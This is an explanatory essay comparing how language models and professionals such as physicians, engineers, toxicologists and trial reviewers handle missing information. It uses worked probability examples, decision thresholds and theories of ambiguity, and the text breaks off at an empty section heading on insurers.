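# Optimism and caution when information is missing: how language models and human professionals compare

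## What counts as optimism or caution about missing information

Doctors, lenders, lawyers and engineers often have to judge a case before they have all the facts. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge many of the same cases. A common claim is that models fill gaps in the information with favourable assumptions, while experienced professionals treat those gaps as a reason for caution. The researcher Maximin Lange makes a version of this claim in *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). Lange says that a thoughtful clinician faced with an unfamiliar patient would reply, "I need more information before I can say anything useful here," and that the model "would not."

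Take a man of 58 who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The pain has gone and the tracing of his heartbeat looks normal. His record should also hold a troponin result, from a blood test that shows damage to the heart muscle, and it doesn't. Someone asks a judge, who may be a physician or a language model, whether the man can go home. The judge has at least six responses open:

- Assume a value silently: "He is at low risk and can go home." This makes sense only if the troponin was normal.
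- Assume a value openly: "If the troponin was normal, he can go home."
- Give a range: the risk is very low with a normal result and high with a raised one.
- Choose the safer action: keep him in and take blood.
- Ask: "Did anyone run a troponin test, and what did it show?"
- Decline: "Nobody can settle this from the record."

The troponin result is *missing information*, meaning a fact that is absent from the case as presented and would change the judgement or the decision. The man's shoe size is also absent, but it doesn't count because it would change neither. In practice, it is harder to tell whether an absent fact matters. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) cut the second half off the last message in a set of medical conversations to see how models would respond. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened prompts and judged 14 of them still answerable.

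The first two responses on the list are *gap-filling*, which means proceeding as if the missing fact had a particular value, whether or not the judge states the assumption. The assumed value can be reassuring or worrying. A judge who assumes the troponin is raised and admits the man is gap-filling, and so is one who assumes it is normal and sends him home.

*Abstention* means withholding a definite answer, whether by declining to give one, pointing out what is missing or asking for it. If the judge abstains even though the troponin result is in the record, that is a *false abstention*. A definite answer when the record warrants none is a *false commitment*. Afrasyab uses "abstention" only for multiple-choice questions, where a model can pick an option such as "not enough information". A written reply can advise, hedge and ask a question in the same paragraph, so for written replies Afrasyab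 contrasts an appropriate response to missing information with "unsafe over-commitment", a confident answer given as if the information were complete.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, permits any combination of asking questions, stating assumptions, making an informed guess, taking a safe action and explaining what further information would help when information is missing. In one example, a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI prefers a reply that admits the label is illegible and asks for the name of the drug. It rejects both a flat "I can't answer that" and a reply that the pill looks like ibuprofen.

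### Three kinds of gap

The troponin result may exist but be missing from the record because nobody copied it over from the laboratory. Somebody has the result, so asking will get it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes how often this happens in American courts, where people without a lawyer may leave out important facts because they don't know which ones matter. A gap can also be evidence about the missing value, which is called *informative missingness*. For example, if doctors at this hospital skip the troponin test only for patients who look well, a missing result is mildly good news.

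Other missing facts are unknown to everyone, such as whether the man will have a heart attack next spring. A judge who won't act without that answer has to wait until spring, so giving a range or taking the safer action is more useful here than asking a question.

Information can also be missing because the judge never learned it. Suppose the record does give a troponin value, but the judge doesn't know what level that laboratory counts as high. The case is complete, and a better-informed colleague could decide it. The judge can look up the threshold or hand the case over. Lange's complaint conflates this kind of gap with the first. The model had trouble because its training had never covered the patient's context, whereas the imagined clinician asks for more information about the case.

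OpenAI's list of the causes of uncertainty includes limits of knowledge, outdated knowledge, private facts, future events and doubt about what the user wants. For example, someone who asks for popular colleges in Rochester may mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. OpenAI wants the model to assume New York and mention the assumption.

An unstated wish is easy to confuse with a missing fact, and this confusion affects at least one widely quotable figure. For *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), researchers listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, left some of them out of the prompts (the instructions given to the model), and checked whether the output met them anyway. The models often guessed what the user wanted, though inconsistently. Lou and Shin cite this work as showing that models silently supply assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time. But the experiment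 counted how often an output met a requirement that the prompt had left out, which is closer to a success rate, and did not measure how often a model invents a fact about a patient or a lawsuit.

### Optimism, overconfidence and leniency

A judgement is *optimistic* when it errs towards a welcome outcome, such as a healthy patient, a sound borrower or a low risk. *Overconfidence* means being more certain than one's accuracy justifies, in whichever direction one errs. *Leniency* means giving higher ratings than a reference group at every level of information. Each can occur without the others, though discussions of AI tend to treat them as one fault.

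Suppose 100 men have records exactly like the one above, with no troponin result, and 20 of them have heart damage. (The numbers are invented.) The *reference answer*, the judgement that best uses the available information, is then a 20% risk for each man. Both people and models can be scored against it. Three physicians, Adams, Baker and Clark, review the records.

Adams puts every man's risk at 10% and says it could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. The estimate is optimistic because the correct figure is 20%. Adams isn't overconfident, though, because the range is wide and includes 20%. When the troponin results are on file, Adams agrees with everyone else.

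Baker labels 20 of the men ill and 80 well, and is certain about each one. Nothing in the records distinguishes the men, so Baker is in effect picking at random. On average, 4 of the 20 labelled ill will really be ill, and so will 16 of the 80 labelled well. That makes 16 false alarms and 16 missed cases, so Baker is wrong about 32 of the 100 men despite being certain. The missed cases may do more harm, but the two kinds of error are equally common, so Baker does not lean towards good news.

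Clark gives the correct 20% and doesn't pretend to know more. The hospital also asks for a score out of ten for each man's fitness to go home, and Clark scores one point higher than the other physicians do, on complete and incomplete records alike. Clark is lenient, but this may not be an error, since the other physicians could be too strict.

Leniency and accuracy also vary separately among language models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 versions of an *LLM judge*, a language model used to grade another model's answers. All 60 had accuracy between 92.7% and 98.3%. But on items where the judges nearly all agreed, the leniency rate was 0% for some underlying models and 100% for another, and a longer, more detailed prompt cut the overall rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Rewriting a judge's instructions can therefore make it much stricter with little effect on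 its accuracy.

For the same reason, a favourable average score proves little about how a judge treats missing information. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), a study of merchant risk assessment, LLM judges gave scores 0.46 points higher on average than the consensus of 26 payment-industry experts. Taken alone, that difference is a sign of leniency. It would be evidence of optimism about missing facts if it widened when the judges had less information.

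OpenAI's Model Spec addresses overconfidence, but not whether an error is optimistic or cautious. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under this ranking, a confident false all-clear is as bad as a confident false alarm.

### The trouble with "conservative"

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had human experts and language models estimate how much AI adds to the danger from cyberattacks. They describe the models as often "more conservative" because the models predicted a smaller increase. This is a fair description of a forecast, since the models expected less to change. But it is misleading for someone deciding how much to spend on defence, because a low estimate, if wrong, understates the danger. The same number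 can therefore be conservative as a forecast and optimistic as a safety judgement.

Other writers use "conservative" in different senses. OpenAI recommends "safe, conservative actions" where information is incomplete, meaning actions that avoid irreversible harm. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, "conservative" self-evaluation means marking one's own work strictly. People who praise professionals usually have in mind choosing the action that limits harm if the missing fact turns out to be bad, and *cautious* is a better word for that. Such an action may protect one party but not another. A lender who refuses an applicant with no credit history protects the bank, but the applicant goes without the loan.

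Optimism is a fault in a belief and caution is a choice of action, so one person can show both. A physician might wrongly believe that a man with chest pain is almost certainly fine, and still order a troponin test. The popular claim that models are optimistic and professionals are cautious compares a model's belief with a professional's action. A fair comparison would look at the beliefs of both or the actions of both.

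### How developers make a language model

In the first stage, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout a body of text. A program compares each prediction with the real token, calculates how much each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. *How models are made*, a set of UT Austin teaching slides, describes this as "blame assignment" repeated for trillions of tokens.

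A language model trained only to predict text just continues the text it is given. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows this with two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B. Both receive a message from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The version trained only on text prediction continues the message like any other text, because nothing marks it as one side of a conversation.

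After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust its weights again in *post-training*, using demonstrations of good answers and preferences between competing ones. This stage shapes how the model answers people, and developers' opinions about hedging influence it. In *Claude's Constitution*, a long statement of intended character that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith reject help given in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". OpenAI wants its models to attempt most tasks and mention what further information would improve the result, with more caution where the stakes are high. Both companies ask for answers without asking for good news, and a model trained to prefer answering could wrongly commit to either good or bad news.

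Developers give some models, called *reasoning models*, further training in writing out extended working before they answer, and reward the working that leads to good results. Three of the four models that Afrasyab tested were flagship reasoning models. This training changes a model's weights, whereas a prompt changes only its answer. Two researchers who give the same model different instructions can therefore form different impressions of how optimistic or cautious it is.

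### The claim in three parts

The popular claim contains three statements that an evaluator can test separately:

1. As information shrinks, models' judgements lean further towards the favourable outcome.
2. As information shrinks, experienced professionals lean further towards caution.
3. The difference remains when both get the same case, the same instructions and the same stakes.

Let *b*(*k*) be the average amount by which a judge's estimated chance of a good outcome exceeds the reference answer when the case contains *k* relevant facts. According to the first statement, *b*(*k*) rises as *k* falls. Adams fits this pattern because *b* rises from zero to 10 percentage points when the troponin result is missing, as Adams then gives each man a 90% chance of being well and the reference answer is 80%. Baker's *b* stays at zero, however far off the individual guesses are. Clark adds the same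 extra point out of ten with or without the troponin result, so Clark's *b* does not rise.

Much of what people say in support of the claim doesn't bear on this prediction. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases and found them much better at naming a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open. The researchers say models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", which is a serious failing in a clinical tool. But the finding is more about models settling on an answer too early than about whether that answer is optimistic, since a model can also settle too early on cancer.

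For the second statement, the natural measure is how often professionals choose the harm-limiting action as facts are removed from a case. Real clinicians may fall short of Lange's ideal of the "thoughtful clinician". Those who do become cautious may read the missing fact as a bad sign, fear blame if things go wrong, or feel *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones when the stakes are equal. For example, many people offered a prize for drawing a red ball would rather draw from a bag with 50 red and 50 black balls than from a bag whose mixture is unknown. They can prefer the first bag without having any mistaken belief about what is in the second.

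The third statement is the most demanding because physicians and models work under different conditions. A physician on a ward can order the missing test, will probably hear about it if the man collapses at home, and may face a complaint. A model in an experiment may have to reply with a single letter, and it faces no consequences. Small details of the instructions also matter. In Afrasyab's multiple-choice tests, the prompt included a warning that insufficient information might be one of the options, so Afrasyab treats the results as close to a best case. A physician who had to answer by letter alone, with no telephone and no patient to worry about, might seem much less cautious. If the difference vanished under equal conditions, the first two statements could still describe ordinary practice accurately, but the setting would explain the contrast between model and professional.

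## What a good judge does with a gap

Calling a judgement optimistic implies that a different judgement would have been right. When the missing fact is a test result, a judge can work out the right judgement with ordinary probability.

Take a clinic where 10% of the patients who come in with a certain complaint have a serious disease. (All the clinic's numbers are invented.) A blood test for the disease has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that 90% of ill patients test positive, and a *specificity* of 80%, meaning that 80% of healthy patients test negative. Among 1,000 patients the results look like this:

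| Result | Ill | Healthy | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Negative | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The physician must either refer each patient to a hospital or send them home. Sending an ill patient home costs 100, in some unit that covers suffering and money alike, and referring a healthy patient costs 5. The two correct decisions cost nothing. If *p* is the chance of disease, sending the patient home costs 100*p* on average and a referral costs 5(1 − *p*). Referral is cheaper when

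*p* > 5 / (100 + 5), or about 4.8%.

So patients with a positive result go to the hospital and patients with a negative one go home.

### Filling in the likelier result

Now suppose the clinic's computer has lost one patient's result, and that it loses results purely by chance. There is a 27% probability that the result was positive, which would make the chance of disease 33%, and a 73% probability that it was negative, which would make it 1.4%. The average over both is

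(0.27 × 33.3%) + (0.73 × 1.4%) ≈ 10%.

An accidental loss gives the physician no information about this patient, so the physician returns to the 10% figure for all patients. That is well above 4.8%, so the right decision is to refer.

It is a mistake to fill the gap with a single value instead of averaging over both possible results. A judge who does this will probably pick the negative result, because it is nearly three times as likely, then put the chance of disease at 1.4% and send the patient home. Each step sounds sensible, but the judge has ignored the 27% of cases with a positive result, which include 90 of every 100 ill patients. If the computer lost the results of 1,000 patients, sending them all home would cost 10,000 and referring them all would cost 4,500.

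The error is optimistic here only because most patients test negative. In a clinic where 60% of patients were ill, 62% would test positive, and a judge who filled in the likelier result would err towards bad news, raising the estimated chance of disease from 60% to 87%. Similarly, a language model that fills in the likeliest value will err towards good news wherever most patients are healthy or most borrowers repay, even if it has no general tendency to favour good outcomes. An evaluator who uses only routine cases like these can't tell whether a model has that tendency or is just filling in the likeliest value.

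### Caution without pessimism

The physician who refers the patient thinks there is a 90% chance that the patient is well, which is accurate and not pessimistic. The physician is cautious only because missing the disease is 20 times as bad as a wasted trip to the hospital.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit the general form of this rule to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Let *B* be what an ill patient gains from treatment and *H* what a healthy patient loses by it. Treating and not treating are equally good when *pB* = (1 − *p*)*H*, which gives a threshold of

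*p* = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*).

With *B* at 100 and *H* at 5, this gives the clinic's 4.8%. Published examples can be similarly lopsided. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a loss of 95 to an undetected disease, 15 to a detected one and 5 to a needless intervention. Detection therefore reduces the loss by 80, so the threshold is 5/85, or 5.9%.

How bad each error is depends on the person it affects. A patient who dreads hospitals might rate the harm of a needless referral at 15 instead of 5, which raises the threshold for referral to 13%. At a 10% chance of disease, that patient is right to go home. Two judges can agree on the probability and disagree about the action without either making a mistake, and an evaluator who doesn't state how bad each error is may misread a difference in values as optimism or caution.

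According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, the model is little used in practice because its thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones physicians act on. They suspect the thresholds looked wrong partly because the formula was misused. It assumes that the chance of disease and the value of each outcome are independent, which is false when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot. Using the formula in that case counts the clot twice. They propose assuming that the patient has the underlying condition, and comparing the risk of a new clot with the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If blood thinners did harm equivalent to a 2% risk of a clot and prevented 80% of clots, a patient should take them when the risk of another clot exceeded 2.5%. So when a physician's decision differs from a textbook threshold, either could be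 wrong.

### When a gap is evidence

Everything so far assumed that the computer loses results by chance. Statisticians classify other possibilities with a scheme that goes back to Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. In the plain wording of *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, there are three cases:

- Data are *missing completely at random* when every value has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out.
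- Data are *missing at random* when that chance is the same within groups that the observed data define. A scale may fail more often on soft floors than on hard ones, but if someone noted the floor, its failures are accidental among scales on the same kind of floor.
- Data are *missing not at random* when neither condition holds. The scale may fail more often under heavy objects, so that the missing weights are mostly large ones.

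The name "missing at random" misleads many people, because such data can be missing much more often in some groups than in others. Suppose that half the clinic's patients come at night and half by day, and that 15% of the night patients and 5% of the day patients are ill. The night staff lose 60% of results and the day staff lose 20%. Of 1,000 patients, 400 then have no result, and 50 of those 400 are ill. For a judge who ignores the time of arrival, a missing result raises the chance of disease from 10% to 12.5%. A judge who reads the time on the record should say 15% for a night patient and 5% for a day patient, whether the result is lost or hasn't come back yet, because the loss gives no further information about illness once the time is known.

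Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that causes gaps in the data. When the analyst is reasoning from probabilities, the data must be missing at random, and the process must share no unknown quantity with what the analyst wants to estimate. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always gives correct answers.

When they fail, the missingness may be informative. Suppose that nobody lost anything, and that the clinic's doctors choose whom to test. They are good at spotting illness, though they don't write down their impressions, and they test 90% of the ill patients and 60% of the healthy ones. Of 1,000 patients, 10 ill and 360 healthy ones have no result. A patient without a result then has a chance of disease of

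10 / (10 + 360) ≈ 2.7%.

This is below the 4.8% threshold, so if nobody can run the test now, the physician should send the patient home. A physician who raised the figure to 6% "to be safe" would refer all 370 patients, at a cost of 1,800 instead of 1,000. The threshold already fully accounts for the harm of missing a case, so raising the probability counts that harm twice.

A missing result can also raise the chance of disease. If the doctors tested 60% of the ill and 90% of the healthy, perhaps because the sickest patients couldn't wait for a blood test, 40 ill patients and 90 healthy ones would have no result, and the chance of disease among them would be 31%. The record looks identical in all these clinics, so the judge can tell a 2.7% risk from a 31% one only by knowing how the clinic works. An experienced physician probably knows this about their own hospital, but a model given only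 the record has to guess.

For data missing not at random, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about why they are missing, or running what-if analyses to see how much the answer depends on the assumptions. At the clinic, suppose the judge knows that doctors test 60% of healthy patients but doesn't know what share of ill patients they test. The judge can calculate that sending an untested patient home is right only if doctors test more than 82% of the ill, and so needs to find out whether the rate is above 82%, not its exact value.

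### When asking is worth its cost

Often the best response to missing information is to get it. In the example of the lost test result, where the patient has a 10% chance of disease, referring the patient without the result costs 4.5 on average. Suppose the physician instead telephones the laboratory and acts on the result. Out of every 1,000 patients, 10 ill ones will test negative and 180 healthy ones will test positive, and these errors cost an average of 1.9 per patient. Knowing the result is therefore worth 2.6, so telephoning the laboratory or repeating the test is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

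Pauker and Kassirer turned this reasoning into a rule with two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Below the lower one, the *testing threshold*, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the *test-treatment threshold*, the physician should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two thresholds.

Suppose the time and discomfort of the clinic's test count as a loss of 1. Testing first and then acting on the result gives an average loss of 1 + 10*p* + (1 − *p*), where 10*p* comes from ill patients with a false negative and (1 − *p*) from healthy patients with a false positive. This is better than sending the patient home when *p* is above 2.2%, and better than an immediate referral when *p* is below 21.4%. A patient with a 10% chance of disease should therefore have the test. The untested patient at 2.7% narrowly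 qualifies too, although going home was right when no test was available.

Even a free test is useless if the physician would do the same thing whatever it showed. This happens when the chance of disease is below 1.1%, because a positive result would still leave it under 4.8%, and when the chance is above 28.6%, because a negative result would still leave it over 4.8%. Asking for more information in these cases looks careful but doesn't help the patient. The number of questions a judge asks is therefore a poor measure of caution, since a judge who always asks will do so even when the chance of disease is 1% or 40%.

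### When nobody knows the odds

So far the judge has known the relevant rates, or at least what to compare them with, but real judges often don't. Economists call a situation *ambiguous* when there is too little evidence to support a single probability, and they disagree about what a rational person should do in it.

The disagreement goes back to Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. In one version of Ellsberg's thought experiment, an urn holds 30 black balls and 60 others that are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball, and a player can win $10 by betting on its colour. Many people would rather bet on black than on red. Many of the same people would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". If they had definite probabilities in mind, the preference for black would mean

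P(black) > P(red),

and the other preference would mean

P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(red) > P(black), which contradicts the preference for black, so no set of probabilities fits both choices. Together, the choices violate the Savage axioms, the standard postulates of rational choice under uncertainty. Ellsberg replied that the behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that many reasonable people do not want to change it.

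In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied a rule that permits it, *maxmin expected utility*. The decision-maker keeps a whole set *C* of probability distributions that might be correct, works out the expected value of each option under every one of them, and scores the option by its worst case:

*V*(*f*) = min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*u*(*f*)].

Here *f* is an option, *u* is the value of its outcomes and E*ₚ* is the average under distribution *P*. A bet on black wins a third of the time whatever the urn contains, while a bet on red might never win, so black scores higher. "Red or yellow" is certain to win two thirds of the time, while "black or yellow" might win only a third of the time, if all 60 unknown balls are red, so "red or yellow" scores higher and the rule reproduces both preferences.

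The economist Leonid Hurwicz had earlier proposed a less gloomy rule, which gives some weight to the best case as well:

*H*(*f*) = α × (best expected value) + (1 − α) × (worst expected value).

When α is 0 this is the maxmin rule, and a higher α means more optimism. (Some later authors attach α to the worst case instead, so the same number can mean opposite things in different papers.)

At the clinic, suppose doctors test 60% of healthy patients and between 75% and 95% of ill ones. The chance that an untested patient is ill is then between 1.4% and 6.5%. Three judges with this same evidence can reach different decisions. One who assumes the midpoint, 85%, calculates a 4% chance of illness and sends the patient home. One who follows the maxmin rule compares worst cases. The average loss could be as much as 6.5 if the patient is sent home and at most 4.9 if the patient is referred, so this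 judge refers the patient to the hospital. One who follows Hurwicz's rule sends the patient home if they give the best case a weight of more than about 32%.

The case for the maxmin rule rests partly on Ellsberg's examples and partly on a proof. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions must choose as if following this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as consistent ranking. A less familiar one is that mixing two options with the same sure prize never reverses the preference between them. Another, *uncertainty aversion*, is that someone indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much. In the urn example, a player may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on yellow, but tossing a coin to decide gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the mix of red and yellow balls, and many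 people would find that reassuring.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that such choices look reasonable only until the decision-maker has to act more than once. An ambiguity-averse person may let money already spent affect what they do next, or turn down free information. The urn illustrates the second problem. Before the draw, a player using the maxmin rule prefers "red or yellow", which wins two thirds of the time, to "black or yellow". Suppose the player could first learn, at no cost, whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black. The chance of black is now between one third and one, and the chance of red is between zero and two thirds, so the player switches to black. The player would then win on black or yellow, the plan they liked less at the start, so a player who foresees the switch would turn down the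 information.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it absurd for the player to turn down free information. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the player values information but values commitment more, and turns the information down to avoid changing their mind later. On this account, a theory has to give up at least part of one of three things: a fully general treatment of ambiguity, choices that depend only on what is still ahead, or a guarantee that people stick to their plans. The reply defends the player's consistency, but it would do little to reassure a patient whose physician would rather not see a free test result.

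People differ a good deal in how they handle such problems. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices about dividing money among three accounts. One account had a known one-in-three chance of paying out, and the chances for the other two were unknown. On average, the choices suggested only mild ambiguity aversion. A model that puts weights on the best and worst cases better explained the choices of 43% of the participants, while a model that assumes one fixed set of probabilities better explained those of 45%.

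The dispute affects the comparison between models and professionals only when the range of plausible probabilities straddles the 4.8% threshold. If the whole range lies above the threshold, every rule here leads to a referral, and if the whole range lies below it, every rule leads to sending the patient home. When the range straddles the threshold, the reference answer for the action depends on which rule one accepts.

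### When silence is bad news

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people avoid the unknown mixture out of habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet may have fixed the odds, so it makes sense to be wary. People carry that wariness into experiments where nobody is trying to cheat them.

A good judge is similarly wary when information is withheld. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyse sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

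Suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 10, all equally common, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If no seller showed a report, buyers would expect 5.5. Sellers with a 6 or more would gain by showing theirs, which would leave only cars scoring 1 to 5 without a report, with an average of 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then gain by showing theirs too. The average would fall to 2, so sellers with a 3 would disclose, and then those with a 2. In the end, only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain from showing the report, so buyers should assume that a car without one scores 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

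The result needs strong assumptions. According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, silence no longer means the worst if disclosure is costly or if the silent party may have nothing to disclose. Suppose half the sellers never had an inspection. Sellers with a score of 4 or less can now stay silent and pass as uninspected, while those with a 5 or more still show the report. The average score of a silent seller's car is then about 4.6, which is below the 5.5 for cars in general but far above 1. The laboratory experiment described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* suggests that buyers may be less suspicious than even that average warrants.

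In Rubin's terms, a score that a seller withholds is missing not at random, because the score itself determines whether the buyer sees it. A judge therefore has to ask who left the gap and what they stood to gain. A business that applies for a loan and leaves out last year's accounts probably has them and knows that the bank wants them, so the bank has good reason to lower its estimate of the business. Lou and Shin describe people without lawyers who omit facts out of ignorance, including some that would have helped them. The laboratory that failed to send the troponin result gained nothing from the omission.

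## How human professionals treat missing information

The second part of the popular claim is that experienced professionals become more cautious when they have less information. This is easiest to check in written rules, because several professions have set numerical values for how much caution to add when a fact is unknown.

### Safety margins for unknown facts

An engineer who has to judge whether an old building would survive an earthquake often has no drawings and doesn't know how strong the concrete is. European engineers follow Part 3 of a standard called Eurocode 8, whose first British edition is BSI's *BS EN 1998-3:2005* (2005). It defines three levels of knowledge and recommends a *confidence factor* for each. Without the original construction documents, an engineer reaches each level by doing at least this much work:

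| Knowledge | Beams, columns and walls inspected | Material samples per floor, for each type of element | Confidence factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 20% | 1 | 1.35 |
| Normal | 50% | 2 | 1.20 |
| Full | 80% | 3 | 1.00 |

The engineer divides the average measured strength by the factor. If the concrete samples average 27 megapascals, an engineer with limited knowledge of the structure assumes a strength of only 20.

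In one kind of calculation the engineer multiplies instead. A beam that bends slowly can pass its load to a column that would snap without warning, and a stronger beam passes on more load. To work out that load, the engineer treats the same 27-megapascal concrete as if its strength were about 36 megapascals. Nobody could believe that the concrete is both weaker and stronger than the samples suggest, so these adjustments reflect caution rather than pessimism about the concrete. In each calculation the engineer uses the value that would do more harm if it were true. The structural model of the whole building keeps the plain average.

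The factors themselves began as expert opinion. Franchin (2021), in *Second generation Eurocode 8 Part 3*, calls them "judgemental". Romão, Guedes and colleagues (2008), in *Adequacy of the EC8-Part 3 Proposed Confidence Factors*, checked them by asking how badly a few samples could overstate the true average strength. If concrete strength varies with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, the factor an engineer needs after *n* samples is

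1 + *z* × 0.20 / √*n*,

where *z* depends on how sure the engineer wants to be of not overestimating. One sample and 95% confidence give 1.33, two samples and 90% give 1.18, and three samples and 75% give 1.08. Romão and colleagues concluded that 1.35 and 1.20 were adequate and that 1.00 was too low. The close match owes something to their choice of confidence levels, which fall as knowledge rises. At 95% throughout, the same formula gives 1.33, 1.23 and 1.19. Either way, the standard falls furthest short at the level it calls full knowledge.

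BSI's *Eurocode 8* (2025) will fully replace the old edition in Britain in March 2028. Its safety factors still depend on how much the engineer knows, but the drafters calibrated them to a target level of reliability. Franchin gives an example from the 2020 draft, a concrete member with short overlaps between its steel bars. Its factors are 1.67, 1.62 and 1.57, from the least knowledge of the construction details to the most. These factors also cover errors in the engineer's formulas. Since the three are so close, most of the margin in this example protects against something other than missing details.

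Toxicologists also divide by a factor for each source of uncertainty. To set a safe level of exposure, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts from a dose observed in a study. According to FEMA, the American emergency agency, the EPA typically divides this dose by 3 or 10 for each source of uncertainty, including an incomplete set of studies, and the total reduction ranges from 10-fold to 3,000-fold. In an invented example, a study in rats gives a starting dose of 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The EPA divides this by 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 3 because nobody has done a fertility study, which gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams. If someone had done the fertility study and found nothing new, the limit would be 0.3.

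American pesticide law adds a further tenfold margin to protect infants and children, partly because the data about them may be incomplete. The EPA may use a different factor only if reliable data show that children would still be safe. EPA's *Evaluation of the FQPA Safety Factor for Pyrethrins and Pyrethroids* describes a reduction from 10 to 3 for pyrethroids, a family of insecticides, after a review of the literature. When data on reproductive harm are lacking, the National Research Council's *Evaluating Chemical and Other Agent Exposures for Reproductive and Developmental Toxicity* (2001) recommends extra uncertainty factors and, where possible, a switch to a substance known to be free of substantial risk.

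Each factor guards against a bad answer to a separate question, and a chemical rarely has the worst answer to all of them. A limit 3,000 times below the observed dose, reached by multiplying the factors, may therefore be far stricter than any single gap would justify. It may still be the right limit if banning a harmless chemical would do little harm and allowing a dangerous one would poison children, but the regulator would need to make that comparison explicitly.

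In trauma care, caution means accepting a certain rate of error. Ambulance crews have to choose a hospital before anyone has scanned the patient. In its 2014 guidance, the American College of Surgeons accepted that some 25% to 35% of the patients who go to top-level trauma care won't turn out to need it. It accepted this *over-triage* in order to keep *under-triage*, the share of badly injured patients who don't get that care, to about 5%.

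### When silence may count as good news

Reviewers of medical trials follow a subtler rule. Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, recommends a tool called RoB 2 for judging whether flaws in a trial could have distorted its result. The reviewer answers questions about five possible sources of bias with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. (Researchers have since tried the tool on language models as well.)

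When a trial report leaves out a detail, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, reserve the answer "no information" for cases where a "probably" would be unreasonable. If an experienced unit ran a large trial for regulators and the report omits how the order of treatments was kept secret, a reviewer may answer "probably yes" to the question of whether it was. The tool's full guidance, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, gives an example in the other direction. If a trial's investigators clearly used non-random methods in other recent trials, the reviewer may assume that they did so again. In both examples, the reviewer fills the gap using knowledge of the investigators.

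When "no information" is the right answer, its effect depends on the question. If the question is about signs of a problem, the answer means that the reviewer found none. But missing information is a reason for concern when any competent report should include it, such as how many participants dropped out.

For example, one question in the tool's section on randomisation is whether the staff who enrolled patients could have known which treatment the next patient would get. If the report doesn't say, the proposed rating is "some concerns", or "high" if the groups also differed at the start in ways that chance wouldn't explain. If the staff clearly couldn't have known, and the report omits only how the investigators generated the random order, the rating can still be "low". Even when a reviewer has no information on any of the randomisation questions, the proposed rating is only "some concerns".

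The overall rating is then the worst of the five, although "some concerns" in several areas can add up to "high". One important omission is therefore enough to keep a trial from being rated "low", unless the reviewers override the algorithm and justify doing so. Under the guidance, reviewers also shouldn't guess the direction of a bias without a clear reason. An evaluator who used RoB 2 as a model of professional caution would have to copy all of these rules, because marking every gap as a danger would be stricter than RoB 2 is.

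### What insurers charge for vague odds

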